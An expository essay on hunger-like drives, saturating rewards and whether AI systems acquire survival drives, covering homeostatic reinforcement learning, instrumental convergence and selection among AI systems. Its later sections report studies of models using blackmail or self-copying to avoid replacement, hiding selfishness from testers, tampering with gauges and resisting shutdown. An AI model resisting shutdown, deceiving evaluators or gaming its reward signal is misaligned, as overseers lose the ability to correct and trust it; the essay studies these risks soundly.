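The simulated fly had a feeding reflex but no hunger. Other researchers have built hunger-like drives into ordinary learning programs by giving them internal quantities, such as energy and water, and rewarding them for keeping those quantities near a target. Because these programs deliberately copy the dynamics of drives, they are useful for finding side effects and for testing the claim that a machine is safer if its drives can be satisfied.

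### How staying near a set point becomes a reward

Most of this work builds on a theory that Keramati and Gutkin first published in 2011 and expanded in 2014. As with the thirsty rat, reward is the fall in drive, D, from one step to the next. An agent that seeks reward might not stay healthy, so they had to show that the two aims coincide.

Call the drive D₀ at the start, D₁ after one step, and so on, and let γ discount later rewards. The agent's total reward is

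(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Every later drive also appears twice, so the total equals

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀. As long as γ is below 1, it can increase its total only by keeping later drives small, which means reaching its set points quickly and staying near them.

If γ is 1, the second part disappears and only the first and last drive levels count. An agent that ate on the first day would earn no more reward than one that nearly starved for a month and ate only on the last day. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future at all.

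The simplest version of the drive, D, adds up the squared distances of the agent's internal levels from their set points. If energy and water both have a set point of 100, an agent with 60 units of energy and 90 of water has a drive of 40² + 10² = 1,700.

| Energy | Water | What the agent takes | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 20 units of food | 1,700 | 500 | 1,200 |
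| 60 | 90 | 10 units of water | 1,700 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 60 | 90 | 20 units of water | 1,700 | 1,700 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 20 units of food | 100 | 500 | −400 |

Satiety follows from the formula, as it did for the rat, and so does the order in which the agent should meet its needs. The next unit of energy is worth 79 and the next unit of water 19, so the agent should eat first and turn to water when its energy and water gaps are about equal.

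The system also has no incentive to run down its energy just to get the reward for eating. If it burned 20 units of energy from a full store, it would lose 400 units of reward immediately and regain 400 later, when the reward is discounted.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such agents avoid risk and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In the example, 20 units of food for certain are worth 1,200 to the hungry agent, while a coin toss for 40 units or nothing is worth 800. Losing 20 units would bring a penalty of 2,000.

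### Agents that prepare for hunger

Animals often act before a need arises, and the theory explains why. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, researchers injected animals with alcohol every day, each time after the same cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

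Keramati and Gutkin gave a simulated agent the same cue and a choice between warming itself and doing nothing. The agent learned to warm itself, because warming and alcohol together kept its temperature closer to the set point than alcohol alone did. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn arbitrary preparations, such as pressing a lever for heat when a cue predicts cold, whereas under a rival theory animals could prepare only by reflex.

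An agent that looks ahead may let a need get worse for a while. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to a fever, which moves the body away from its normal temperature but helps it recover from an infection. They also describe simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies without any reward for movement, because food was somewhere else. Two other papers apply the theory to animal data and behaviour. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extends it to eating over long periods, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) extends it to the dopamine response to salt.

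Yoshida and colleagues think hunger-like drives could appeal to engineers because an agent can learn to meet several needs without any reward defined outside its body. The engineer still has to specify the reward function by listing quantities and their set points, and could as easily choose motor temperature as energy. Building in hunger also doesn't make an agent curious. An agent that has found water must keep using it while it searches for food, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for exploring.

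Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) also studied what happens when an agent can't sense all its needs well, in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*. Their agent, built on active inference, lived on a grid of 36 squares with two food tiles and two water tiles. Its stores of food and water shrank at every step, and it died if either ran out. One version read each of its four internal gauges correctly 65 per cent of the time. Another was 90 per cent accurate on the gauge for the need it believed most urgent and 57 per cent accurate on each of the other three.

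In 11 layouts, the agent that spread its precision evenly across its needs survived to the end of 20 per cent of trials, while the agent that concentrated on its most urgent need survived 41 per cent. An agent that concentrated on its least urgent need did worse than the one that spread its precision evenly. Even a planner that knew the true environment survived only about 66 per cent of trials. When food and water took turns as the more urgent need, switching attention between them raised survival by 23.5 percentage points compared with always attending to hunger.

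Grimbly and colleagues also let the agent use the more precise readings in its beliefs but not in its planning, and about half the benefit disappeared. Competition between needs can therefore help a machine with limited senses, but a robot with a cheap, accurate battery gauge would gain little from it.

### When one agent feeds another

Agents that look after themselves might also look after each other. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested this with a simulation based on capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one can reach it. At each step, one agent, the possessor, either eats or passes food to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent has high or low energy, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step unless the agent is fed.

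In one version, the possessor could see its partner's energy. In another it could not, but half of its partner's drive counted as its own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Possessors that only saw the partner's hunger rarely passed any food. Those with only the added drive passed it often, although they couldn't see when the partner needed it. Possessors that had the drive and could also see the partner's hunger passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low. Yoshida and Man found that coupling was also needed in a corridor where the possessor had to carry food to its partner, and in an open field where an injured agent could not move until the other fed it.

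The difference follows from the drive values Yoshida and Man set, about 0.05 for high energy and 3.00 for low. Feeding a hungry partner lowers the partner's drive by 2.94, which is worth 1.47 to a coupled possessor. A possessor with high energy that doesn't eat has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry itself, an expected loss of 0.29. Without coupling, it faces that loss and gains nothing from feeding its partner. If both are hungry, even a coupled possessor does better at that step by feeding itself.

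Giving an agent its own needs therefore did not make it kind. Its designers had to include the partner's need in its drive, much as Byrnes would write sympathy into a reward function.

Yoshida and Man also replaced direct access to the partner's energy with something like a facial expression, a pattern of five numbers that depends on an agent's internal state. The possessor learned to read its own pattern, then used what it had learned to read its partner's. This worked because both agents produced expressions in the same way. A robot that tried to read people like this might fail, because people may not express their internal states as it does.

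### Fear for cars and learned cues for robots

Other engineers have built in a version of fear. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for self-driving cars modelled on the amygdala and the circuits it influences. The controller predicts how the car and its neighbours will move over the next few steps. It turns the predicted danger into a risk signal and a safety signal, named after noradrenaline and serotonin.

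When the combined signal is mild, a long-term policy drives the car and weighs the fear each action would cause against its reward. When the signal is strong, an emergency policy takes over and chooses only from actions inside a safe region, whose boundary depends on the riskiest vehicles nearby. Rong and colleagues report that their controller succeeds more often than existing methods, finishes sooner and recovers faster from collisions. They criticise an earlier fear-based controller for assigning a fixed level of fear to each situation, so it reacted much the same way whether or not the next car was about to turn.

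The engineers took the idea of switching between deliberate and defensive action from the brain, but they chose what the car would fear by deciding that it should avoid collisions. Copying this circuit wouldn't give a car other fears, such as fear of the dark or of being scrapped.

Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, copied another feature of animal motivation. An animal that has learned that a sound predicts food tends to approach or become more active when it hears the sound, even if that doesn't help it get the food. Shan and colleagues gave a similar bias to simulated vehicles searching for a hidden target without satellite navigation. Local radio features served as cues that attracted the vehicles to informative areas and repelled them from hazardous ones. A "motivational gate" penalised wasteful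 behaviour more heavily as battery charge and mission time moved away from their normal range.

The vehicles learned faster and spent less time in areas of high uncertainty than vehicles with standard reinforcement learning. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that such biases can lead animals to make poor choices, and a vehicle might inherit this weakness, heading for a promising signal when the best route leads away from it. They designed the gate to add a limited penalty instead of multiplying the reward, so an almost empty battery can't destabilise what the vehicle learns.

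### Whether having enough makes a machine safe

Mineault and colleagues hope that saturating rewards would stop a machine from turning the world into paperclips. For example, if the reward is the reduction in squared distance from a set point of 1,000 paperclips, the first paperclip earns 1,999 points, the thousandth earns 1, and the next one loses 1. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues more generally, in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024), that bounded goals lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

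A machine that has enough today can still have reason to guard against future shortages, because its total reward depends on all its later drives. Suppose the warehouse robot has a full battery, but at any step there is a 1 per cent chance that its charger is broken and its drive is 1,600 instead of zero. By the formula for total reward, the expected loss from this risk is 1 per cent of 1,600, or 16 points. If the robot takes over a second charger that fails independently of the first, the expected loss falls to 0.16. A third such charger reduces it to 0.0016.

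The robot therefore always gains something by hoarding, but never more than 16 points. A machine that earns one point per paperclip has no such limit. The limit is useful only if the robot loses points for taking chargers from other people. A penalty of 17 points would be enough to deter it, provided that the engineers thought to include one and the robot couldn't evade it. Nick Bostrom described a related problem in *Superintelligence*. A machine whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips can never be completely sure it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to check again.

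The formula doesn't always give an agent a reason to survive. Reward is a change in drive, so an agent whose drive stays constant gets no reward, and neither does one that has been switched off. A hungry agent with a meal in reach loses reward if it is switched off, but an agent at its set points doesn't. It might even gain, because any future hunger would lower its total. For example, in Yoshida and Man's simulation, a run ended if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps, yet uncoupled possessors didn't learn to feed their partners to keep their own runs going.

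Agents with hunger-like drives work to avoid starvation without valuing survival itself. But some design choices would give them a reason to resist being switched off, such as adding a penalty for dying or treating being off as having an empty battery.

A useful machine also has a job besides looking after itself. Candia-Rivera combines the two by subtracting a cost for internal imbalance from the reward for the task:

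reward = task reward − λ × cost of imbalance

The constant λ determines how much the imbalance matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for a serious internal failure. With a simple subtraction, however, a large enough task reward can always make up for it, because adding a hunger that saturates doesn't limit the task reward. If λ is 1 and exhausting the battery subtracts 1,600 points, the robot will exhaust it if doing so lets it deliver 2,000 more parcels at one point each.

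Pihlakas would therefore limit the task as well. Open-ended goals such as earning money would bring diminishing returns, and the weight on a safety goal would rise steeply as the agent moved further from it. A warehouse's finite number of daily orders is a natural set point for parcels, but a company that wants as much profit as possible has no such number to give its machine.

All these calculations also assume that the agent's gauges are accurate. If the robot can change its battery reading to 100, its drive falls to zero even as the battery runs down. The robot has no reason to raise the reading past that set point, whereas a machine that maximises a score can always write in a higher one. But the robot would still have a reason to stop people from correcting the gauge.

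### Whether addiction comes with the mechanism

Animals already have a version of this problem. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, taste can stand in for nourishment, so a sweetener that tastes like 20 units of food but contains none would fool their agent. An agent with 60 units of energy would get a reward of 1,200 from the first mouthful. Its energy would still be 60, so every later mouthful would bring the same reward. The formula produces satiety only if what earns the reward also changes the body. Keramati and Gutkin use errors of this kind to explain why animals overeat very tasty food. The sham-drinking experiment showed that real animals can partly correct these errors.

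Most models of drug addiction attribute it to a faulty learning signal. According to *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013), earlier theories treat addiction as a disorder of habit learning. In David Redish's well-known 2004 version, a drug keeps the reward prediction error above a certain level however well the animal predicts the drug's effect. The value of a cue for an ordinary reward of 1 stops rising when it reaches 1, because the error is then zero. If a drug keeps the error at 1 or more, and the animal adds a tenth of the error to the value of the drug's cue each time, that value keeps rising by at least 0.1 with every dose.

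Such models can't easily explain why addicts often pursue a drug they say they hardly value. The 2013 paper attributes this to an imbalance between levels of decision-making, in which habits favour the drug even though conscious plans don't.

Gribkova, Catanho and Gillette (2020), in *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision*, simulated a foraging animal that became addicted to a drug. They based its decisions on the neural circuits of a predatory sea slug. The animal could eat a harmless prey, an unpleasant prey and the drug, each with its own smell. The drug gave a very large reward but no nutrition.

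Their model has two kinds of regulation. Eating makes the forager full, as in the homeostatic theory. The forager's reward circuit also has its own set point. When large rewards arrive often, a connection in the circuit weakens, so the same reward has less effect. When the rewards stop, the circuit's output falls below normal.

The forager usually found the drug by accident while hunting nearby prey. It soon ate the drug more and more often, got less reward from it, and went through brief withdrawals between doses. When Gribkova and colleagues removed the drug, the forager went through a longer withdrawal, during which it ate prey indiscriminately. They then introduced an item that smelled like the drug but gave no reward. The forager quickly went back to eating it, even though it had recovered from withdrawal, and took much longer to lose interest.

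Craving and withdrawal had different causes. The forager sought the drug mainly because it had learned a strong association with the smell, which could happen to any system that learns from reward. Withdrawal came from the adapting reward circuit, so a system built without that circuit would not experience it. A warehouse robot that learned it could earn points by waving one parcel past a scanner might do so all day. Its engineers would have to copy the adaptation too for it to become less satisfied with each scan and indiscriminate when the scanner broke.

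The simulation doesn't establish how likely this is, because Gribkova and colleagues chose to include an item with an enormous reward and no benefit. But it shows that homeostasis doesn't always prevent excess. One homeostatic mechanism limited how much prey the forager ate, while another caused the addiction's cycle of tolerance and withdrawal.

### Set points in a language model

Pihlakas has built grid worlds that test whether an agent stops when it has enough. In the first, the agent loses points for eating too little or too much, so one that simply maximises what it eats fails. Harder versions add drink, which can't make up for a lack of food, and then gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit but should collect in balance. In another version, food grows back more slowly as it becomes scarce, and never returns if the agent eats it all.

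In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave similar tasks to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small and far behind the models of late 2026. At each of 100 steps, the model read the state of one or two needs and its latest rewards, then replied with the amounts it wanted to consume. Each need also drifted at random. The model earned one point for every unit it consumed, but if a need was more than ten units off target, it lost ten points for every unit the need was off. Each model took each test ten times.

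With one need to regulate, both models mostly kept it near its target. With two, they often managed both for a while and then let one drift far from its target, although the needs were independent. In one run, GPT-4o mini balanced both for about 40 steps but finished with the second need 227 units above target. In its worst run, it raised its request by five units almost every time and finished with the second need 10,978 units above target, while the first was still only three units from its own. Near the end of that run, it was earning about 325 points a step from consumption and losing about 110,000 for the excess.

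A related test had no upper targets, but each further unit was worth less and the model could collect only ten units per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one of two goals for 90 steps and ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint to balance the goals helped but did not prevent such failures. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models rarely recovered once they had begun to fail this way.

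They offer several explanations. The models may fall back on a tendency to maximise that they picked up in training, or they may copy the pattern of their own recent answers. The worst run fits copying better. Nothing limited how much the model could request, so if it were maximising consumption, it could have asked for a million units at once. Instead, it raised its requests in steps of five, as if continuing a number series.

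The failures are also weak evidence about agents that learn from homeostatic rewards, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose explained the set points in a prompt and did not train the models on them. A language model can lose track of a drive described in its prompt, while a homeostatic agent's reward function stays the same at every step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose building diminishing returns into the training of language models, which would test the idea more directly.

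*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) instead proposes keeping the set points outside the language model. In this design for chat agents, a separate program tracks needs such as competence, affiliation and nurturing, and calculates how far each is from its target range. The program then chooses a type of action, such as clarifying or empathising, before the system produces any text. Mikeda and Goertzel want the agent to keep its needs within bounds so that it doesn't become an endlessly nurturing caretaker.

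This would make the failures in *BioBlue* easier to prevent, because ordinary code would keep track of the targets. It would also introduce motives that a plain chatbot might not have. An agent with an unmet need for affiliation could have a reason to keep a lonely user talking. Mikeda and Goertzel also deliberately included self-preservation in a higher goal called individuation, which pulls the agent towards a stable identity as well. A second higher goal pulls it towards exploration and change.

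## How drives can arise without any brain-like design

Mikeda and Goertzel deliberately wrote self-preservation into their agent. Other researchers expect it to appear even in machines whose designers never mentioned survival or copied any part of a brain. If they are right, the warehouse company can't rule out a drive to stay switched on just by leaving the hypothalamus out of its robot. Such a drive could arise as a means to another goal, through selection among competing AI systems, or from training on text written by people, who have motives themselves.

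### Survival as a means to an end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so a robot clever enough to foresee this will try to prevent it. It will also try to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources, because doing so helps it play more and better chess. Omohundro claims that the same pressures apply to sufficiently powerful systems with almost any goal, whether they use neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

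In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. He argues that machines would have a drive to protect their goals. If a malicious program gave a book-loving machine the goal of burning books, the machine would go on to destroy what it now values. It therefore has a reason to resist the change even if nobody threatens to switch it off.

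The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form under the name instrumental convergence. Survival and resources raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. They will do so only if their goals extend into the future, they understand that someone could interrupt them, and they can prevent this in a way that helps their goals more than it harms them. Bostrom adds that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if it has no easy way of doing so or has rivals as powerful as itself.

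Bostrom considers the word "drive" misleading here. Filing a tax return helps people with many different goals to avoid trouble, but nobody has a drive to file one. An animal's fear doesn't depend on its other goals in this way, and a mouse will run from a dark shape overhead even if it has no further goal that requires it to survive. A machine that preserves itself only as a means to a goal has no reason to keep running once it has reached that goal, or if another machine would pursue the goal equally well. A warehouse robot of this kind might let the company scrap it in favour of a faster model, but resist if engineers tried to reprogram it to sort letters.

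In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. Gallow found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or keep more options open. Gallow found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. But engineers don't choose goals at random, and a permanent task such as keeping a warehouse in order gives a machine more reason to avoid interruption than most random desires would.

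### The 2019 exchange over a cup of coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online discussion in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, challenged LeCun and Zador when they published their article. Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that disables the person. If coffee is worth 1 point and the person switches the robot off with probability p, the robot expects 1 − p points if it ignores the button and 1 point if it presses it. To maximize its reward, it should press the button even if p is only 0.01, although it has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

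LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself after it has delivered the coffee. He said that only a very foolish designer would leave safeguards out of its objective, and only an incompetent one would leave no way to add more later. He added that people could attack the machine physically or build a specialised machine to defeat it. Zador doubted that attacking people would be the robot's best plan, since they might retaliate. In Russell's example with p at 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 points for pressing the button would deter the robot, as would a 2 per cent chance that pressing it would lead someone else to stop the robot.

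Russell answered that this changed his example without refuting it. He was arguing that a machine can act as if it wanted power or survival even when nobody has built in such a wish. He added that companies do give powerful systems bad objectives. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had said that the company stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, and he gave this as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell took it as proof that the company had chosen the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving such problems, while Russell was not.

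LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than hardwired objectives do. As evidence, he noted that solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate one another. But the strength of an instrumental motive depends on how much the agent stands to gain, and an orangutan would gain little from dominating animals it rarely meets. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of shutdown is worth a hundredth of a cup of coffee to Russell's robot, but 10,000 parcels to a robot that expects to shelve a million.

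*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* describes the exchange as confusing and possibly disorienting to newcomers. It is easier to follow if one separates an innate drive to survive from survival as a means to another goal. LeCun and Zador had good reason to say that a machine won't have an animal's survival instinct by default, but Russell was right that a machine without that instinct could still resist being shut down.

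The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends LeCun's side in a March 2026 essay for Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*. No chess program resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate, because its goal applies only within the game. Boudry thinks every AI's goals should likewise apply only while it is running, and should always give way to new instructions. He might also add a rule that sets the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

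If engineers could build a machine that didn't count anything after its shutdown as a loss, it would have no reason to prevent the shutdown. The zero-reward rule is weaker because a machine that cares about future reward gets none after a shutdown anyway, so it loses nothing if it resists and gets caught, and gains if it succeeds. Chess programs are poor evidence about more capable planners because they don't represent the off switch.

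### Selection among AI systems

LeCun and Zador reasoned that AI lacks a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI will undergo natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin had given three conditions for this process: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems also vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects this competition to produce selfish AI systems because natural selection tends to produce selfish animals.

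In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from reproducing. In the wild, where nobody controls reproduction, traits that help an animal survive and obtain resources nearly always spread. Under domestication, people decide which animals reproduce, so the traits they want spread instead. Boudry and Friederich regard today's AI as domesticated because people decide which systems to develop, release and discontinue.

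Resistance to deletion can spread through a population of AI systems unless testers remove enough of the resisters. Suppose 1 per cent of the systems resist deletion. In each round, their owners delete 10 per cent of the ordinary systems but only 5 per cent of the resisters, and replace them with copies of the survivors. After 50 rounds, resisters make up about 13 per cent of the population. If testers also remove one in ten of the remaining resisters each round, the share falls below 0.1 per cent over the same period. To keep the share from growing, they have to remove at least one in nineteen each round.

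Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer under commercial competition because customers and regulators demanded it. They acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses and that engineers understand its workings less well. They don't think this makes selection blind, since breeders shaped crops and animals without knowing about DNA. Limited understanding could still make selection less effective, because testers who can't see how an AI works will catch fewer systems that resist control. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either, since an army could select AI systems for lethality, as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression.

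A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this is close to circular, because the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. Instrumental convergence, which they leave out of their paper, could provide that reason. A robot whose only goal was to shelve parcels might behave well under testing to stop engineers from changing that goal, even if earlier selection had not made it selfish.

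Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money, many generations of this competition would probably favour machines that resist being switched off. But they add that very intelligent machines might plan their own development, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind.

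### A drive without a reward

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) used selection to produce something like a drive on a very small scale. A simulated body moves around a virtual Petri dish that contains food. A weak automatic force pushes it towards a rough estimate of the food's position, and a controller with at most twenty adjustable numbers adds its own push. Each controller has a clock that runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. The controllers get no reward for finding food and can't sense how much time they have left.

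In the first version of this world, selection produced controllers that pushed constantly backwards, which Shkolnikov had not intended. This froze the body's heading and kept it just inside the feeding zone without using any sensors. Shkolnikov then made the rough estimate out of date so that constant pushing no longer worked reliably, and the controllers evolved to steer by a local signal from the food. The share of time near food rose from 3.4 per cent to between 68 and 86 per cent in three runs, compared with 40.5 per cent for the best constant push and 67.4 per cent for a controller that Shkolnikov designed by hand.

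Shkolnikov also swapped the left and right food signals after the controllers had learned to use them. Populations that could no longer evolve spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food. Those that could still evolve reversed their response to the signal and did better than the best constant push in all three runs.

The experiment suggests that a machine's direction can come from Byrnes's reward-function slot or, in an evolving population, from the rule that determines which versions continue. However, Shkolnikov chose that rule by making food prolong a controller's life. The controllers can't register a need, so they lack hunger and satiety, and Shkolnikov found no evidence that any individual controller tried to preserve itself.

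### Motives learned from human text

Language models can acquire human motives without planning or selection, because they learn from what people have written. As Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2*, a language model learns during pretraining to predict the next piece of text and then writes by outputting its predictions, so it tends to write what people write. A brain can't turn observation into action so directly, because predicting someone's speech means predicting sounds, while speaking requires commands to the mouth. Byrnes holds that people imitate others only because they want to, and that this motive ultimately comes from reward.

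Byrnes gives the example of watching a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream. A person without social drives would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but would join the queue only if they already wanted some. A language model doesn't need to want ice cream to write what Ahmed would say. Byrnes thinks that a model that learns to imitate human behaviour also picks up human-like desires, habits and beliefs, because these underlie the behaviour. If so, a language model, unlike a machine with a copied cortex, resembles people in what it seems to want even though it doesn't learn as they do.

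In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami tested language models for a survival instinct by having them control agents in a simulated world that die when their energy runs out. The agents shared resources and reproduced when energy was plentiful. Under extreme scarcity, agents controlled by the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80 per cent. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure through a lethal poison zone, compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent. An agent that valued survival only as a means to the treasure would have had little reason to abandon it. The behaviour more likely comes from human text, which is full of people who put their lives before their instructions.

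For Anthropic's 2026 paper *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and identified a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They then altered these patterns in an early version of the model during a test in which it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Without these changes, it used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Blackmail became more common when they strengthened the pattern for desperation and less common when they strengthened the one for calm. The experiment shows that representations of human emotions can affect what a model does, though it can't show whether the model feels anything.

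### Stories, prompts and Hinton's reply

Boudry thinks blackmail tests mainly show that language models are good at continuing stories. In one test, Claude managed email for a fictional company and discovered that the executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the plan. Boudry points out that every detail of the scenario hinted at blackmail, and that colleagues in the emails lamented the shutdown as if it were a friend's execution. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says a model placed in a romance novel would write romance just as readily.

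Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from transcripts. In July 2025 Hinton told a London audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers would replace it, and that such systems want to survive as people do. The essay traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. The researchers told the model to advance renewable energy at all costs, then showed it an email in which the company said it no longer shared this aim and was therefore shutting the model down. The email also explained how the model could copy itself.

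Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic report. He also repeated his view that any smart agent will adopt survival as a subgoal. This is Omohundro's argument, and it fits the Apollo test well, because the researchers gave the model a goal and copying itself helped the model pursue it. But the argument undermines Hinton's comparison with people, who usually want to live whether or not they have a task to finish.

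Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that Hinton's argument misrepresents how intelligence works. A person who goes to fetch coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources first. This is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent agent will try to accumulate resources. But people have many other aims that limit how far they will go for coffee, so the example is less reassuring about machines trained to maximise a single score.

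Another Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), provides some evidence on whether models are only acting out a story. In one version of its blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. In another, the rate was 55.1 per cent when the model stated that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was knowingly playing a part, although a model can continue a story without recognising it as one. Some models also used blackmail when they faced replacement but no conflict over their goals, which human stories explain better than instrumental convergence does.

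Even if stories explain all of this behaviour, it could still do harm. Boudry and Mitchell both warn against giving such systems access to a bank account, even if the systems are only playing a role. A robot that blocked its off switch would cause the warehouse company much the same problem whether it acted out of fear or imitated robots in stories.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an AI would care about its survival only if it had a body that maintained itself and could fail. He imagines a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise but overheats if it practises too much. The robot might ask to postpone a job until tomorrow, because existing would matter more to it than the job. By this standard, no chatbot has an animal-like survival drive. But Di Paolo's account doesn't refute Hinton's argument, which requires only that a machine protect itself for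 the sake of a task.

### Imitation and the mathematics of 2026

Byrnes thinks language models owe their abilities mainly to imitation, and he illustrates this with made-up figures for a difficult proof. In his example, a model's chance of writing the proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 10⁻³ after pretraining, and 0.3 after several kinds of reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, he infers that models that rely mainly on imitation will never get far beyond the knowledge in their human-made training data.

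AI made major progress in mathematics later that year. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. According to Williams, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, then proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. This 1859 conjecture is about a function that governs how often prime numbers occur. The proof has 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

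If Byrnes meant that language models can't discover important things that nobody knows, these results refute him. He could reply that the models are no longer mainly imitators. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and Byrnes accepted that enough reinforcement learning might make his description of language models out of date. But that reply would weaken his forecast that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI, because it implies that reinforcement learning can take language models far beyond human knowledge.

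Byrnes could also point out that people were still involved. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Byrnes's claim is about AIs that keep learning for centuries without help, as in his sealed box. A commenter on his February post compared such AIs to people who forget everything after an hour but can take notes, and wondered whether they could still invent almost anything. Byrnes rejects a similar suggestion in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, saying that notes can't replace real continual learning. The proofs of 2026 don't settle this, but they make the limit he proposes for language models much less plausible than it was in February.

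The training method also affects which motives a model is likely to have. Byrnes thinks imitation makes models mostly nice, because most nice behaviour in human text is sincere. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks instead rewards success by any means. He cites reports that models with more of this training lie and cheat more. If reinforcement learning also produced the mathematical results, the most capable models may be losing some of the human motives they learned from text and gaining more general ones.

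Williams notes that the Riemann hypothesis also appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which imagines an AI that converts the solar system into computing material to prove it. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis and nothing of the kind happened, which supports Boudry's view that a system can work on a very hard problem without pursuing it regardless of the consequences. The case is weaker evidence about how a machine would behave if proving the hypothesis were its permanent goal and it could act freely in the world.

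### Which route leads to which drives

| Route | What it requires | General drives | Particular human drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to an end | A goal that extends into the future, and the ability to foresee and prevent interruption | Survival, resources, protection of its goals | None, although the machine might fake them |
| Selection | Systems that vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates | Survival and competition, if nobody controls the copying | Only those that breeders or the environment favour |
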